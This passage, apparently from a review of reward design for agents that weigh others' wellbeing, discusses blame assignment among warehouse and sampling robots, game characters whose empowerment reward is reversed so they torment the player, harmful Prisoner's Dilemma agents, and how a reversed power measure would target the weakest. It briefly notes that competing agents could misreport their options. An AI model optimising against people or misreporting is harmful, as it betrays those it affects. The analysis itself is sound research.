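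Another problem with dividing by the range so far is that one serious harm can make later harms to the same person count for less. If someone's running total has varied between 0 and 10, a one-point loss counts as 0.1. If a disaster then takes the total down to −10, the same loss counts as only 0.05, because the range has doubled. This follows from the formula, but Demir and colleagues' experiments didn't test it.

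### Harm that several agents cause together

Some harm has no single cause. Suppose two robots with large shelves are enough to block a warehouse corridor, and three enter it. If any one of them had stayed out, the other two would still have blocked it. So if we judge each robot by what would have happened without it, none of them has done any harm, even though people can't get through.

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) divides a joint penalty among the robots. A central program has a penalty for each joint state, either built in or obtained from human feedback. For each robot, it considers alternative states that differ only in the relevant features that the robot controls. In the corridor, the program might calculate the penalty if one robot were carrying a smaller shelf in the same place.

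Let *R*(*s*) be the joint penalty in state *s* and *R*\* the largest possible penalty. The program first computes a score for each robot:

$$b_i(s) = \frac{1}{2}\Big(R^* + \epsilon + R(s) - \min_{s'} R(s')\Big)$$

The minimum is over the alternatives for robot *i* that are reachable, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The robot's share of the penalty is then

$$B_i(s) = \frac{b_i(s)}{\sum_j b_j(s)}\, R(s)$$

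Suppose the joint penalty is 6 and the largest possible penalty is 10. One robot could have reduced the penalty to 2, while the other could not have changed it. Their scores are 7 and 5, so their shares are 3.5 and 2.5. The second robot receives over 40% of the blame despite having no way to reduce the penalty. Its share is still smaller than the first robot's, as Rustagi and Saisubramanian intended when they designed the rule to penalize robots less if they are already doing their best.

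That feature helps with the blocked corridor. None of the three robots could clear it alone, so their scores are equal and each receives a third of the penalty. The shares always add up to the full penalty, however many robots contributed to the harm.

Each robot then plans again, putting its own task first and its share of the penalty second. If the designer allows no loss in task performance, the penalty only affects the choice between equally good ways of doing the task, so it can remove a harm only if some optimal plan avoids it. In the simulations, some side effects remained even when every robot updated its plan. Rustagi and Saisubramanian attribute this to the robots putting their tasks first.

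The simulations covered underwater sampling near coral, a shared kitchen and a warehouse. Blame assignment consistently reduced the joint penalty more than the alternatives did. The basic version took about 4 minutes to plan for 100 robots in the sampling task, compared with 1 minute for an adapted considerate reward, and about 205 minutes in the kitchen, compared with 121.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian also ran the sampling task with two real robots, on a map where some side effects were unavoidable. The robots encountered side effects in 40.33% of states when they considered only their tasks, 46.83% with the adapted considerate reward, and 10.33% with a version of blame assignment that had learned to predict penalties in new situations.

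That last result is weak evidence about Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' original method, because the adapted version replaced other agents' values with the part of the joint penalty assigned to the other robots. Rustagi and Saisubramanian suggest that this change made each robot less cautious. The blame-assignment results also cover only cooperative robots whose tasks don't interfere with one another. A competitor could refuse to plan again, or misreport what it could have done differently.

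### The same reward with its sign reversed

A program that can estimate what is good for someone can also use that estimate to harm them if its caring coefficient is negative. Experiments with game characters show that little else has to change.

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, designed a computer-controlled companion for a dungeon game. The companion chooses the action with the highest expected value of

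$$\alpha_C\, \mathcal{E}_{\text{companion}} + \alpha_P\, \mathcal{E}_{\text{player}} + \alpha_T\, \mathcal{E}_{\text{transfer}}$$

The first two terms are the companion's and the player's empowerment. The third, transfer empowerment, measures how much the companion's actions can influence what the player later perceives, and it keeps the companion close enough to help. The weights were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, in that order. In one scenario, an enemy is about to shoot the player, who would lose all empowerment by dying. The player's empowerment is highest if the companion can shoot the enemy at close range or steps into the line of fire.

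Two years later, *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) used the same kind of formula to create an opponent. The default weight on the player's empowerment was now −0.5, with 0.5 on the opponent's own empowerment and 0.1 on transfer empowerment. The opponent blocked the player's movements. When it was able to push, it pushed the player into lava and stopped them from getting back out.

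The researchers then gave the character the ability to heal the player. It still pushed the player into the lava, but healed them when they were close to death, leaving them too weak to escape. Keeping the player alive gave the character something to control, which increased its own empowerment while the player's empowerment stayed low. When the researchers reduced the weight on the character's own empowerment, the character let the player die.

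In another scenario, changing the weights turned a character that waited for the player into one that chased and shot them. Nobody had programmed any of these tactics. But the study was qualitative and didn't measure how often each behaviour occurs, and the experimenters controlled the player.

*Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* pairs several helpful rewards, including the two Prisoner's Dilemma rewards described earlier, with harmful opposites. One harmful agent receives the negative of the sum of both players' payoffs, and another gains instead of losing five points for defecting against a cooperator.

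The harmful version can be hard to tell apart from a selfish agent. In that study's Prisoner's Dilemma, the players' total payoff is 6 if both cooperate, 4 if one defects and 2 if both defect. In a single round, an agent that minimizes the total therefore always defects, as a selfish agent would. The two behave differently only when an agent can lower the total by giving up some of its own payoff.

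Heitzig and Potham's measure gives the most weight to people with the fewest options, which protects them when the robot is trying to increase human power. If the sign were reversed, the same weighting might harm them, because the robot would gain most by taking away their remaining options.
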